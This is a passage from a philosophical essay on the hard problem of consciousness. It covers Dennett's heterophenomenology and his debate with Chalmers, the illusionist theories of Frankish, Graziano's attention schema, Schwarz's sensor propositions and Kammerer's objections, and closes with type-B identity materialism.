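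So the experimenter does not assume that a subject's beliefs about her experience are true. Dennett admitted that this can be creepy. If you ran into his laboratory shouting that the building was on fire, he would write down that you believed it was on fire and ask what it was like to believe that. But experimenters have good reasons to be cautious. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of line drawings and asked whether they were views of the same object. Most people said that they rotated one of the drawings in their mind's eye. They took longer to answer when the angle between the two views was larger, as if they were turning an image at about 60 degrees a second. Other psychologists explained the timing differently, and the argument went on for decades, because the subjects' reports alone could not settle it.

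Dennett's other example was masked priming. An experimenter flashes a word on a screen and immediately covers it with a pattern, and the subject says she saw no word. She then completes a word that begins with "fri". She is more likely to choose "frigid" if the hidden word was "cold", and "fright" if it was "scared". She may have been conscious of the hidden word and instantly forgotten it, or she may never have been conscious of it. She cannot tell which, and Dennett thought experimenters should leave the question open until they have a theory that can answer it.

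Levine objected that a theory of consciousness must account for experiences themselves, not merely people's judgments about them. Dennett replied that if you have experiences you do not believe you have, they are as inaccessible to you as to everyone else. If you believe you have experiences that you do not have, scientists need to explain your belief, not the missing experiences. He concluded that in both cases a theory need only account for people's beliefs about their experiences.

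His reply leaves out the ordinary case, in which someone pinches you, it hurts, and you believe that it hurts. Heterophenomenology cannot establish whether explaining your belief would also explain the pain, and Dennett called the method "the beginning of a science of consciousness, not the end". Chalmers complained that in *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett sometimes slipped from collecting reports to assuming that nothing else needed explaining.

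Chalmers preferred what the psychologist Max Velmans calls critical phenomenology, in which scientists treat a report as a guide to the subject's experience unless they have a particular reason to doubt it. Dennett challenged both men to name one experiment that this method allows and his own, heterophenomenology, does not. Chalmers granted that the two methods allow the same experiments but said that scientists using them would interpret the results differently. This supports heterophenomenology as a laboratory method, but Dennett still needed another argument to show that the functions are all there is to explain.

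### Taking the functions away

In his 1996 commentary on Chalmers, Dennett listed what impressed him about his own consciousness, including delight and dismay, feelings of foreboding, his inability to keep more than a few things in mind at once, and how remembering a death could move him to tears. He thought all of these were functions or dispositions to perform them. If you subtract them, he wrote, nothing is left except some people's "weird conviction" that they have an indescribable residue with no power to delight, annoy or remind them of anything.

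If the pinch did not make you jerk your arm, say "ouch", or want it to stop, if it did not distract you, and if you could not notice or remember any of it, would there still be a pain? It is hard to say what a pain would be like if the person who had it did not mind or notice it, so Dennett seems to have a point.

Chalmers's best reply uses a comparison he credits to the philosopher Gregg Rosenberg. Colours have hue, saturation and brightness. If you subtract a colour's hue, arguably nothing that matters to how it looks is left, but the colour is still more than its hue. In the same way, pain may require functions without consisting only of functions. I think this is right. Dennett subtracts the functions and finds that the feeling has gone too, whereas the zombie thought experiment removes the feeling and keeps the functions. Both could be correct, because functions could exist without feeling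 even if feeling never exists without functions. To rule out zombies, Dennett needs to show that nothing could be missing once all the functions are in place, and subtracting them does not show that.

Chalmers also disputed Dennett's list. He was not convinced that a feeling of foreboding is purely a matter of function. When he looked inward, the most obvious things he found were the experience of emotion and the visual field, which Dennett had left out. He joked that the list might be accurate for Dennett himself. More seriously, he attributed Dennett's view to what Dennett had called his own "third-person absolutism", the policy of looking at everything, including oneself, from the outside. From the outside, one mostly sees people's reactions and abilities. The hard problem is about how things are from the inside, so Chalmers thought that a philosopher who adopts this policy has already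 assumed that functions are all there is.

Dennett had suggested one reason that does not depend on the policy. He wrote that he could not even tell what he was thinking about if he could not identify his states by their functional differences. Chalmers considered two ways to read this. If it means that the brain picks out an experience by its function, it explains how the brain recognises the experience but not what the experience is. If it means that people have access only to functions, it asserts exactly what Chalmers denied. Dennett could have used the coffee tasters to support the second reading, because Chase cannot separate the taste from his reaction to it. But Chase has trouble comparing tastes years apart, and he can tell how the coffee in his mouth differs from a glass of milk.

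Dennett also asked what independent evidence Chalmers had for adding experience to the fundamental features of physics, and said that without it one might as well add cuteness. Chalmers answered that experience was the thing he wanted to explain, not something he had introduced to explain something else. He asked in return what evidence physicists have for space and time that does not already involve space and time.

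### And then what happens?

In *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness*, Dennett (2018) asked again, as he first had in 1991, what something causes, enables or changes once it enters consciousness. He thought that researchers tend to follow signals inward from the eyes and ears until they "reach consciousness", then stop and leave the rest to introspection. In his view, if researchers went on to ask "And then what happens?", they would dismantle the hard problem piece by piece.

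Dennett started from how the senses work. The eye turns light into nerve impulses, and nothing in the brain turns the impulses back into colours. A DVD carries colour information so that a screen can re-create the colours for a viewer, but the brain has no screen or viewer. Its circuits use the information directly to guide behaviour. He concluded that the brain has no place for qualia if they are properties of brain activity itself rather than properties it represents, and he thought that people believe in them because of a false analogy with pictures. We can look at both the paint of the Mona Lisa and the woman it depicts. In our own experience we find only what the brain depicts, but we imagine that there is something like paint as well.

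Dennett illustrated his alternative to qualia with TeX, the typesetting program written by the computer scientist Donald Knuth. TeX puts "glue" between the words on a page, which stretches and shrinks until each line fits the margins. The glue is not shiny and has no smell, because Knuth gave it only the properties it needed. Block believes that experiences have properties beyond what they represent, which he calls mental paint. Dennett was willing to accept mental paint if it was virtual, like Knuth's glue, and only had to do whatever we think qualia do.

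Anyone who thinks that a pain is more than its functions faces a hard question about what the hurting does. If it makes you pull your arm away or keeps you awake, scientists can look for the mechanism. If it does nothing, the epiphenomenalists are right, and the hurting plays no part even in your saying that it hurts.

But a person can agree that pain has effects without agreeing that it consists only of those effects. Virtual glue has only the properties Knuth gave it, so it has no smell. Nobody designed pain from a list of requirements, so a complete list of its effects may not fully describe it. The point about nerve impulses does not rule this out either. Block never thought that anything in the head turns red when someone sees a red barn, and he allows that mental paint may be a relational property of neurons.

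Dennett also admitted that his replacement for qualia was unfinished. He blamed much of the resistance to his view on his failure to offer a persuasive alternative, and he called the idea that brains run something like virtual glue "a very promising hunch".

### Is this a refusal?

In 1988 Dennett wanted anyone who appeals to private felt properties to prove first that they are not making a mistake. Chalmers thought the burden of proof was on Dennett, who had himself called his view radical and counterintuitive. Chalmers also conceded that his own arguments take consciousness for granted in a sense that Dennett disputes, so each starts from an assumption that the other wants defended.

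Dennett argues that the question is empty rather than refusing it, because he thinks that "the feeling itself", as something beyond its functions, refers to nothing. He makes a good case against feelings that are private, intrinsic and directly known. But a person can ask why a pinch hurts without believing in feelings of that kind, and his case against her is much weaker. She can accept that pain requires functions and has effects, and still ask why it hurts.

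Dennett's wording strengthened the charge that he refused the question, because many readers took his claim that there are no qualia to mean that no one feels pain. He could have said instead that the way a pinch feels is real and consists of functions. In a note to *Quining Qualia*, he wrote that the choice between eliminating something and explaining it in other terms is often more about tactics than doctrine. He chose to deny qualia because he thought a milder statement would let the old confusions back in.

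## Illusionism: explaining why experience seems to have a feel

Dennett denied that experiences have special felt qualities, but he did not finish explaining why people are so sure that they do. Frankish made this explanation the central task in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016). He proposed the name "illusionism" for the view that introspection represents experiences as having phenomenal properties, such as the painful feel of a pinch, when they have none.

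Frankish compares feeling with psychokinesis, the supposed power to move things by thought alone. Suppose a performer seems to bend spoons with his mind. A scientist could accept that he does it and add a psychic force to physics, accept it and look for an explanation in known forces such as electromagnetism, or conclude that his mind bends nothing and find out how the trick works. Radical realists, such as dualists, take the first approach to feeling, and most materialists take the second. Illusionists take the third, denying that experience has a feel and trying to explain why it seems to.

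Illusionists do not have to solve the hard problem, since they think there is no feel to explain, but they do have to explain why there seems to be one. Frankish calls this the illusion problem. Similarly, astronomers who deny that there are canals on Mars need not say who dug them, but they should be able to say why careful observers drew them on maps. Frankish accepts that illusionists need to give such an explanation and admits that his article does not provide it. He thinks the illusion problem is "not easy but not impossibly hard either". So the charge of refusal, in its simplest form, does not apply to illusionists, because they offer to answer a question that they think should replace the original one. Critics can still ask whether illusionists can answer the new question, and whether the answer would explain why a pinch hurts.

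### Strong and weak illusionism

Many materialists think that introspection misleads us in some ways. They say that pain seems private and impossible to describe but is a physical state that other people can study. Frankish calls this weak illusionism, because it treats the feel of pain as real and only its mysterious features as illusory. He defends strong illusionism, which treats the feel itself as illusory.

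He explains the difference using quasi-phenomenal properties, which he called zero qualia in his 2012 paper. When someone pinches you, some pattern of activity in your brain causes you to represent yourself, in introspection, as having a state with a hurtful feel. That pattern is a quasi-phenomenal property. It may be very complicated, but there is nothing "feely" about it, and neuroscientists can study it like any other brain activity. Strong illusionists say that introspection responds only to such properties.

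A weak illusionist has to say that the feel of experience is something more than an illusion of feel, and Frankish doubts that she can, for the reason he gave against diet qualia. If she adds nothing, she is like someone who says that psychokinesis is real because some people can create the illusion of it. He thinks that many materialists hold illusionist theories without admitting it. They identify the feel with a function, such as the brain's monitoring of its own states. Frankish thinks these theories sound plausible only because anyone whose brain performed that function would judge that her experiences had a feel.

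A materialist can resist this pressure by saying that the feel just is the brain process and that nobody can explain why. Frankish concedes this, but suggests that others may prefer "an explicable illusion to an inexplicable reality".

Strong illusionists accept that people have toothaches and enjoy coffee. In the interview *Illusionism and Its Place in Contemporary Philosophy of Mind* (Frankish and Sklutová, 2022), Frankish says that our lives are full of conscious experiences, which affect us powerfully, and that it is natural to talk about how they feel. He rejects only the theory that having them means being directly aware of private mental qualities.

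In his 2016 article, Frankish compares talk about feels with talk about a play. After a performance of *King Lear*, Lucy says that Lear's anguish was heart-breaking. Her remark makes good sense, but the anguish she is talking about is fictional. There was no anguish on the stage, and the actor's gestures were not heart-breaking in themselves. Frankish thinks people talk about the feel of their experiences in much the same way, except that most of them take the fiction to be real.

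The comparison with fiction does not help Frankish much with pain. Nobody has to do anything about Lear's anguish, whereas someone with a broken leg needs a doctor. Frankish can answer that the distress, the wish for the pain to stop and the disruption to the person's day are all real, and that only the extra inner quality is fictional. But then the analogy covers only the part of pain whose existence is in dispute.

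Frankish's main reason for suspecting an illusion is that a feeling can affect what you think and do only if your brain represents it. He imagines a creature that has feelings but no introspective representations of them. It could not notice its pain, remember it, complain about it or dread it. So even if feelings exist, our confidence in them depends on representations, and introspection gives us no independent way to check these, as we can check whether a stick in water is really bent by taking it out. Since feelings fit so badly with everything else science has found, Frankish concludes that the representations are probably wrong.

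The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, whose work Frankish discusses, compares the apparent feel of experience to an ungainly wooden object that looks like an impossible triangle, but only from one angle. He proposes that a brain state could similarly look ordinary to a neuroscientist and seem magical to the person introspecting it. He thinks the illusion evolved because it makes animals take more interest in being alive.

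### Does the illusion itself have to be felt?

A straight stick can look bent because the way a thing looks can differ from the way it is. Searle argued that feeling allows no such difference: "where consciousness is concerned the existence of the appearance is the reality". On this view, a pinch that seems to hurt does hurt, so an illusion of pain would already be a pain.

Frankish replies that "seems" can mean two things. If "it seems to hurt" means that you have an inner experience with the same feel as pain, then it does hurt. Illusionists mean that you represent yourself as being in a state with that feel, and a representation need not have the properties it represents, just as a nurse's note describing severe pain has no feel of its own.

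But a chart is not under an illusion, so illusionists have to say what else a person needs in order to be under one. In the interview, Frankish says that being under the illusion of perceiving something means undergoing all the psychological effects that perceiving it would have. Someone who hallucinates a dog believes there is a dog, feels frightened, remembers being bitten and looks for the door. Similarly, someone under the illusion of a hurtful feel has all the beliefs, wishes and emotions that being aware of one would cause. Frankish understands these effects in functional terms. He thinks critics suspect the account is circular because they picture an illusion as a show in an inner cinema, which would need a spectator with real feelings. In his view, the only subject of the illusion is the whole person.

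This reply shows that illusionism does not contradict itself, but not that pinches only seem to hurt. A critic can still insist that being in pain is very different from representing yourself as being in pain. Frankish answers that this is just what the two sides disagree about.

The disagreement continues in the comments on *Grokking illusionism*, a blog post by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021). One reader accepted that seeing blue is nothing but computation in his brain, which amounts to a kind of story about blueness, but asked, "Why does that story have any phenomenology to it?" Carlsmith answered on the illusionists' behalf that it has none. The story describes a feel of blueness without creating one, just as a story can describe unicorns that don't exist.

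Another reader objected that we know what a unicorn would have to be like, so we can tell that there aren't any, but we have no such independent standard for the feel of blue. We can only say what we mean by pointing to the experience, so whatever we are pointing to would be the feel, even if it is a computation. In *Why Qualia Aren't Like Unicorns*, Clark, who accepts that pinches hurt, also rejects the comparison. He argues that felt qualities are part of the content of consciousness itself, not merely things we have beliefs about.

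### Representing a feel that nothing has

If illusionists explain feeling by representations, they also have to explain how those representations get their content. The philosopher Katalin Balog raised this problem for Frankish. People can think about water because they have drunk it and washed in it, but how did anyone come to think about a hurtful feel if nothing has ever had one?

Levine had raised a similar difficulty about how rich and definite our thoughts about feels are. He suggested that when you think about how a shade of red looks to you, the feel itself is part of the thought, much as a word in quotation marks is part of the sentence that mentions it. On that account, nobody could have such thoughts unless feels existed.

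Frankish doubts that including a thing in a thought is enough to make the thought about it. He says that putting iron filings into a symbol would not make it a symbol for iron. Rey adds that the brain would need some mechanism to detect a feel included in a thought and pass the information on. An illusionist could then use the same sort of mechanism and leave out the feel.

Frankish also sketches how people might come to think their experiences have a feel when they do not. People may have a general idea of a simple inner quality that they know directly, whether they are born with this idea, work it out or learn it from others. They can also recognise some of their own brain states when these occur, without thinking of them as brain states. By combining the two, they can think of "that kind of inner quality". Frankish compares them to a gullible guest at a séance who says "that kind of ectoplasm".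 The guest sees something and could recognise it again, but it is not ectoplasm.

This would explain why people think of pain as private and mysterious. It does less to explain why pain seems to *hurt*, since the idea of a simple inner quality applies equally to the taste of milk. Frankish would have to say that the difference lies in how each state affects us, so that pain seems to hurt because it alarms us and we want it to stop. He has offered a mechanism like this, but the neuroscientist Michael Graziano has worked out a more detailed one.

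### Graziano's attention schema

A man called Bob says, "There's an apple in front of me. It's red." In *Illusionism Big and Small*, Graziano (2024) explains Bob's statement by working backwards. Bob's speech muscles moved because certain neurons fired, and these were responding to activity in brain areas that handle concepts. Those areas had information from his visual system, which had built a model of the apple from the light that reached his eyes. The model is a simplification, because it reduces the complicated mixture of wavelengths the apple reflects to a colour.

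Bob then adds that he has a subjective experience of the apple. Graziano thinks the same kind of explanation must apply. Bob could not say this unless his brain contained the information that he has an experience, and Graziano thinks this information comes from another automatic, simplified model.

Graziano's answer is attention, the process by which signals in the brain compete and the winners grow stronger and have more effect on everything else. His theory runs as follows:

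1. Bob's attention strengthens the signals in his brain that carry information about the apple.
2. His brain builds a model of this attention, because a system can control something better if it has a model of it. Graziano calls the model the attention schema.
3. The model leaves out neurons and signal strengths, which are of no use for this purpose. It represents attention only as an intangible mind taking vivid hold of the apple.
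4. The areas that handle concepts and speech draw on the model, and Bob says that he has an experience.

According to Graziano, people report "a ghostly, non-physical essence, a magical ability to mentally possess items" (quoted in Closer To Truth's *Graziano's Attention Schema Theory*).

Graziano named the attention schema after the body schema, the brain's model of the body. A man with his eyes closed can tell you that something about a metre long, with a joint in the middle, is attached to his right shoulder and raised in the air. He cannot sense its bones or blood vessels this way. After an amputation, he might still report a limb. It is more sensible to explain these reports by a rough model of the arm in his brain than by an invisible ghost arm that usually moves along with the real one.

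Attention is a good candidate for what the other model represents, for three reasons. It is a physical process that affects neurons, so the brain can detect it. It resembles experience as people describe it, since both involve taking hold of one thing at a time and being able to act on it. The two also nearly always occur together. A driver who says he was not conscious of a road sign, for example, was almost certainly not attending to it. Experimenters have separated attention from reported experience, though with difficulty. Graziano does not see this as a problem for his theory, because the body schema is sometimes wrong too.

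Graziano also argues against theories in which the brain produces a feeling as something extra. Such theories try to explain how neurons give rise to the feeling, but they also need to explain how the feeling acts back on neurons so that Bob can talk about it. Graziano calls this missing step Arrow B. Bob's brain has a complicated pattern of blood flow, but he can't report it, because no part of his brain turns it into information he can use. To report an extra feeling, he would need neurons that detect feeling as the cells in his eyes detect light, and nobody has found any.

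This is a serious problem for epiphenomenalists. But anyone who thinks that the feeling simply is a brain process can easily reply that neurons can detect brain processes. Graziano rules this out by requiring neurons that respond to the feeling itself and not to whatever physical process causes it. That requirement assumes that the feeling and the process are different, which this opponent denies.

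Graziano would rather call consciousness a caricature than an illusion. A picture of a house that has been photocopied until it blurs still shows a real house, though the house itself isn't small, flat or smudged. He finds it unlikely that evolution would produce a model of nothing. Susan Blackmore, a psychologist and fellow illusionist, objects in *But AST really is illusionism* that he and his colleagues weakened their position by not calling it illusionism from the start. She quotes his admission that using the name "is the kiss of death for a theory". By Frankish's definitions she is right that the theory is illusionist, because attention is real but nothing in the theory gives it a feel, so it has only quasi-phenomenal properties.

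Graziano's theory is better at explaining why Bob says he has an experience than why he says one hurts and another tickles, since he can attend just as closely to a pinch as to a feather. Graziano would presumably attribute the difference to the brain's other models, which contain information about the skin, but the brain could have that information without anything seeming unpleasant.

In the interview Frankish suggests that the brain models its own *reactions*. A pinch sets off alarm, expectations, memories and a wish to get away. He thinks humans evolved a way to track such reactions because it let them tell one another how things had affected them. The tracking produces only a rough sketch of the whole pattern. You can recognise the pattern, compare it with others and tell whether it is pleasant, but you can't break it into parts or even tell that it is a pattern of reactions. So it seems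 to you like a simple quality that you cannot define. This explains the pinch and the feather better, although Frankish offers it only as an outline.

### A robot and a tablecloth

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz arrived at a possible source of the illusion by asking how an agent should change its beliefs when its senses are unreliable. The main example in his *Imaginary Foundations* (2018) is a robot looking at a tablecloth in a dimly lit room. At first, the robot gives equal probability to the cloth being red, green or blue. Its camera then sends a signal that, because the light is poor, could come from a cloth of any of these colours, but is twice as likely to come from a green one.

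The robot needs a way to enter the signal into its calculations. Schwarz adds a bare label, say "A", to the propositions that have probabilities. Whenever the signal arrives, the probability of A becomes 1. The robot could instead record which electrical events took place in its wires, but that would require a theory of electricity, which it doesn't need to look for tablecloths. Schwarz calls A an "imaginary proposition", by analogy with imaginary numbers, but "sensor proposition" is a plainer name.

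| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before looking | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Probability of A if the cloth is this colour | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| The two multiplied together | 1/24 | 1/12 | 1/24 |
| Probability after looking | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The products in the third row add up to 1/6, the overall probability of A. Dividing each product by 1/6 gives the last row. This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities based on evidence.

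One reason to keep A, rather than have the signal set the probability of green to 1/2 directly, is that the right probability depends on what the robot already had reason to believe. If it had started with a probability of 90% for blue and 5% for each of the others, the same signal should raise green only to about 10%.

The other reason is that the robot may look again. A second look from the same spot will produce the same signal and give it almost no new information. If the robot treated the signal as fresh evidence, the probability of green would rise to 2/3, and after a third look to 4/5. Sensor propositions let the robot avoid this, because after the first look it can give a high probability to receiving A again, whatever the colour of the cloth. Receiving A again then changes the probability of green very little.

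Suppose that the robot can reflect on its own beliefs. It is certain of A and of nothing else about the scene. A does not follow from any description of the cloth, the light or the wires, because the label has no logical connection with them. Even if the robot learned all of physics, it could coherently wonder whether A was true. It might well conclude that each look reveals a fact that physics leaves out, but it would be wrong, because the robot and its world are purely physical.

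Schwarz suggests that we are in a similar position. Mary, the neuroscientist in the black-and-white room, knows all about the brain state that red things cause, but she cannot work out from this which sensor proposition goes with it. If someone shows her a red chip without naming its colour, she becomes certain of a sensor proposition but still does not know which brain state she is in. Zombies are conceivable for the same reason, since no list of physical facts settles whether a sensor proposition is true.

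The account also explains how you can be certain that you are not now on an ordinary ski slope having ordinary skiing experiences, even though you might be dreaming or hallucinating. This certainty is puzzling if experiences are brain states, because you would seem to be ruling out certain brain states without looking at a brain. On Schwarz's account, you rule out the sensor propositions that go with skiing, and these contain no neuroscience.

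Schwarz also uses sensor propositions to explain a less familiar intuition. We can imagine a world in which people on ski slopes have the experience of reading a philosophy paper, and people reading philosophy papers have the experience of skiing. This seems possible but also wrong in some way, as if the experiences did not fit the situations. Schwarz argues that the swap is conceivable because sensor propositions are logically independent of facts about the world. But our senses would be useless unless we began with strong expectations about which facts go with which signals, so we give the swap almost no probability.

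The model is an idealisation. Schwarz acknowledges that exact calculations of this kind would be too much for any brain, and that conscious experience does not simply follow the raw signals from the eyes and ears. He proposes that the brain first processes the signals heavily and then assigns sensor propositions to the results. He argues mostly that this would be a good design for an agent and that evolution is likely to have produced it, though neuroscientists would still have to show that it did.

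### Is "I am in pain" false?

Schwarz's view of pain reports is milder than strong illusionism might suggest. In *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts* (2019), he imagines agents built in this way who have learned to utter a certain sentence whenever they burn their fingers. He thinks the sentence is true in the ordinary sense, because the rules of their language make it the right thing to utter. In a strict philosophical sense it is neither true nor false, because it does not describe the physical world and there is no other world for it to describe. He thinks "I am feeling pain" works in roughly this way in English.

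Schwarz's blog post about the 2019 paper compares this with the view that moral statements do not describe facts but are still worth making. He argues that you should not stop believing in your feelings, because you need sensor propositions to learn from your senses. He can answer Balog's question by saying that a sensor proposition has a function but does not represent anything, so nobody has to explain how it came to represent a feel.

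A reader of the post asked why the physical facts could not make it true that someone is in pain, just as they make it true that there is a chair in the room. Schwarz replied that if they did, one should in principle be able to deduce the pain from the physical facts, and he sees no way to do so. He admits that the assumption that one could deduce it is very controversial. The materialists Chalmers called type-B reject it, because they think one fact can be identical with another even if nobody can deduce one from the other.

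### A program that cannot name its colours

Illusionists have also tried to build a system that makes some of the judgments they want to explain. *A Software Agent Illustrating Some Features of an Illusionist Account of Consciousness* (Muehlhauser 2017) describes a small program written by Buck Shlegeris. The program predates Schwarz's papers and uses ideas from Chalmers and the philosopher François Kammerer, but it illustrates a similar point about limited access.

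The program stores every colour it receives as a number from 0 to 255. Red might be 20. The part of the program that answers questions never receives these numbers, only the differences between them. So it can report whether the first colour was the same as the sixth, and whether it was closer to the second or the third. If you ask whether the fourth colour was 20, it answers "I don't know". The program also concludes that another system could agree with it about every comparison and still have different colours. For example, 20, 25 and 60 differ from one another by the same amounts as 120, 125 and 160.

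People say similar things about red. They can tell you that it is more like orange than blue, but not what it is like in itself, and they can imagine that other people see it differently. The program shows that a system can give such answers merely because one part of it lacks information that another part has, but not that people give them for this reason. Shlegeris, who wrote the rules the program reasons from, found that the logic he used could not express beliefs that someone holds by default and gives up after hearing an argument. Muehlhauser had hoped to add mechanisms until critics could not name a feature of consciousness that the program lacked, but he decided that this would take far more work than he had expected and did not continue.

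### Why this illusion is so hard to doubt

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after you measure them. Frankish expects the illusion that experience has a feel to persist in the same way, so he is not surprised that people who accept illusionism still think of their pains as hurting.

Kammerer argues that comparing experience to a visual illusion does not explain why the illusion of experience is so much stronger. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal, and people who measure them have no trouble believing that they are equal. But many people cannot even make sense of the idea that their pain only seems to hurt.

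Kammerer's answer, which Muehlhauser gives in a summary by Frankish, is that we are born with a simple theory of how minds know things, and that introspection relies on it. According to this theory, we learn about the world through experiences. An experience is misleading if it affects us exactly as an accurate one would, although the thing it presents is not there. Now apply the theory to pain:

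1. A misleading experience of pain would affect you exactly as an accurate experience of pain does, but without any pain.
2. Whenever you have an accurate experience of pain, you are in pain.
3. So if you are affected in exactly that way, you are in pain.
4. A misleading experience of pain would therefore have to occur both with and without pain, which is impossible.

Anyone who thinks in these terms will find an illusory pain as absurd as a married bachelor. Shlegeris put the same reasoning into his program, which derives the conclusion that nobody can be wrong about their own experiences. If Kammerer is right, we believe that seeming to hurt is already hurting because of our inborn theory, and we would believe it whether or not it was true. But a realist can accept the four steps and add that the inborn theory is correct about pain, so Kammerer needs independent grounds for thinking it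 false.

Kammerer also doubts that Schwarz's model can explain how strong the illusion is. He argues that people are not certain of their experiences. A person can mistake a sudden cold sensation for pain, most of us think we see more detail than we do, and some philosophers deny having phenomenal experiences. Schwarz replied in *Kammerer on acquaintance and certainty* (2023) that someone who mistakes cold for pain may be misclassifying the sensation, as one might wrongly call gnocchi a kind of pasta while knowing exactly what they are made of. He added that philosophers who deny phenomenal experiences are rejecting a theory about them, and that a sensor proposition contains no theory.

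Kammerer's second objection, in the comments on Schwarz's post, was that our pains seem directly present to us, as well as certain. Certainty does not usually have this effect, since people can be certain of a theorem or a delusion without any sense that the fact itself is present to them. Schwarz answered that the difference lies in how the certainty arises, because a signal from the senses produces it at once and without reasoning. Kammerer replied that very high confidence would then do just as well, so the certainty that sets Schwarz's model apart would no longer explain the impression. Schwarz still thinks certainty helps, because part of the impression is that the pain is *fully* revealed to us.

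Kammerer also uses the inborn theory to argue that definitions by example, such as Schwitzgebel's, are loaded. He thinks the theory shapes how we conceive of our experiences even when we only point to them.

### Is the new problem easier than the old one?

The philosopher Jesse Prinz objected that explaining the illusion may turn out to be as hard as explaining the feeling. Others have complained that illusionists have not yet explained the illusion. The neuroscientists Marinsek and Gazzaniga, in a passage Muehlhauser quotes, point out that it is much easier to call a magic trick an illusion than to explain how the magician did it. In 2017 Chalmers called the illusionists' accounts "very sketchy", though he thought philosophers and scientists of all views should want better ones.

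Graziano and Schwarz have since improved on the sketches, but some readers who accept such accounts are as puzzled as before. In the comments on Carlsmith's post, Steven Byrnes wrote that he had a more or less complete account, based on Graziano's work, of how a brain comes to declare itself conscious and write essays about it. "Didn't help!" he added. "I find consciousness as weird and unintuitive as ever." Carlsmith was not sure that Graziano had added much to the general idea of a simplified inner model.

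Byrnes's reaction does not count against illusionism, since explaining the Müller-Lyer illusion does not make the lines look equal either. And if the task is to explain why people believe that their experiences have a feel, Prinz's objection is too pessimistic. Brain mechanisms can produce beliefs, and researchers can test whether people have an attention schema or an inborn theory of experience. Explaining the belief may take decades, but it is one of the easy problems.

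Prinz has a stronger case if "the illusion" means everything that happens when a pinch seems to hurt. A critic who thinks this includes a feeling will object that any mechanism an illusionist describes leaves the feeling out. The illusionist can predict this objection, because the mechanism makes people raise it. But a materialist who thinks the pinch really does hurt can predict it too, so the objection does not show whether the illusionist or the materialist is right.

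## Short answers: identity, emergence and "how it feels from inside"

A materialist who thinks that pinches really hurt still has to say how the hurting relates to the brain. Three common short answers are that pain is identical to a certain brain process, that it emerges from the brain's complexity, and that it is how a brain process feels from the inside. Critics complain that none of these explains why a pinch hurts.

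### "Pain just is this brain process"

Type-B materialists, including Papineau, Clark and Hardcastle, give this answer. They expect it to come from scientists finding that some brain process, say the firing of C-fibres, occurs when and only when people are in pain, rather than from reflection on what the word "pain" means. C-fibres are only a placeholder, and Papineau (2010), in *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap?*, leaves open whether pain will turn out to be a particular physical state or a more general one that different bodies could share.

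A match between a brain process and pain would also fit the view that the process produces the pain as something extra. Clark argued in *Function and Phenomenology* that it is simpler to suppose the process and the pain are one thing. Papineau adds the argument from causal closure, that pain could not make people pull their arms away unless it were a physical event.

A critic may accept all this and still ask why C-fibre firing is pain. Papineau answers that identities need no explanation. If you learn that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens, you can ask why he had two names, but not why Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens, because he could not have been anyone else. The philosophers Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker say the same about identities in general.

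Hardcastle compares the critic to someone who asks why water couldn't have been made of something else. Chalmers thinks she has the question backwards. An explanation of water starts from H2O and shows that a collection of these molecules will flow, freeze and boil as water does, whether or not something else could too. The critic similarly wants an explanation that starts from C-fibres and arrives at pain.

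### Do identities have to be earned?

Chalmers's slogan is "No identification without explanation". He thinks that scientists earn their identities by showing how one thing has everything it takes to be the other. Block describes the pattern in *The Canberra Plan Neglects Ground*, crediting it to the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis applied it to mental states, but it is easier to follow with Chalmers's example of genes:

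1. A gene is whatever stores hereditary information and passes it on.
2. Biologists find that DNA stores hereditary information and passes it on.
3. So genes are DNA.

Step 1 comes from understanding the word "gene" and step 2 from laboratory work. The argument doesn't need what Chalmers calls a "Genetic Identity Hypothesis". Mary could work out that genes are DNA without leaving her black-and-white room.

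To treat pain the same way, we would have to define it in step 1 as whatever state is caused by injury and makes people pull away and complain. The first modern identity theorists, U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart, did something like this in the 1950s. On their account, to have a sensation of orange is to be in the sort of state that orange things cause. A type-A materialist can still say this. Type-B materialists deny that the concept of pain is the concept of a function, so they have to add "pain is C-fibre firing" as a separate premise.

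Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, argue that even the identity of Twain and Clemens follows from other facts. Someone could deduce that Clemens was Twain if she knew that a man's parents called him Samuel Clemens, that he published *Huckleberry Finn* as "Mark Twain", and that people who talk about Twain today are talking about the author of that book. They imagine a sceptic who accepts all these facts but insists that Twain never existed, though no further fact could make him right. Someone who knows everything about C-fibres and asks whether their firing hurts does not seem to be making the same mistake.

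Block and Stalnaker doubt that scientists can deduce even ordinary identities from physics and the meanings of words. Nothing in physics rules out "ghost heat", something non-physical that does everything molecular motion does. Scientists ignore it because a world without it is simpler. Chalmers and Jackson reply that this is easy to fix by adding "and there is nothing else" to the physical facts. That rules out ghost heat, but even if you know all about C-fibres and know that there is nothing else, you still can't deduce that their firing hurts.

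Chalmers concludes that type-B materialists are dualists in all but name, at least as far as explanation goes. The dualist says it is a basic law of nature that pain accompanies C-fibre firing, and the type-B materialist says it is a basic identity. Both infer their principle from the same correlations and use it to predict the same reports. Chalmers says that if someone insists on the word "identity", he will eventually stop arguing.

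But if pain *is* the firing, then pain makes you pull your arm away. A law that merely attaches pain to the firing leaves the dualist with the problem of epiphenomenalism, because the pain itself seems to have no effect on what you do.

Papineau also asks what a derivation would explain that an identity based on ordinary evidence cannot. We don't need a derivation to justify believing in the identity. For example, the discovery that H2O expands when it freezes is good evidence that H2O is water, whether or not expansion is part of what "water" means. We don't need one to explain what pain does either. Once we accept that pain is C-fibre firing, the facts about C-fibres explain why injuries cause pain and why pain makes people pull away.

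The critic will say that a derivation would explain why the firing hurts. Papineau thinks asking why the firing hurts makes sense only to someone who still takes the firing and the hurting to be two things. He finds evidence for this in the way people say that the brain "gives rise to" or "generates" consciousness. In Papineau (2019), *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'*, he points out that fire gives rise to smoke, but H2O does not give rise to water, and the books on his shelves do not give rise to his library.

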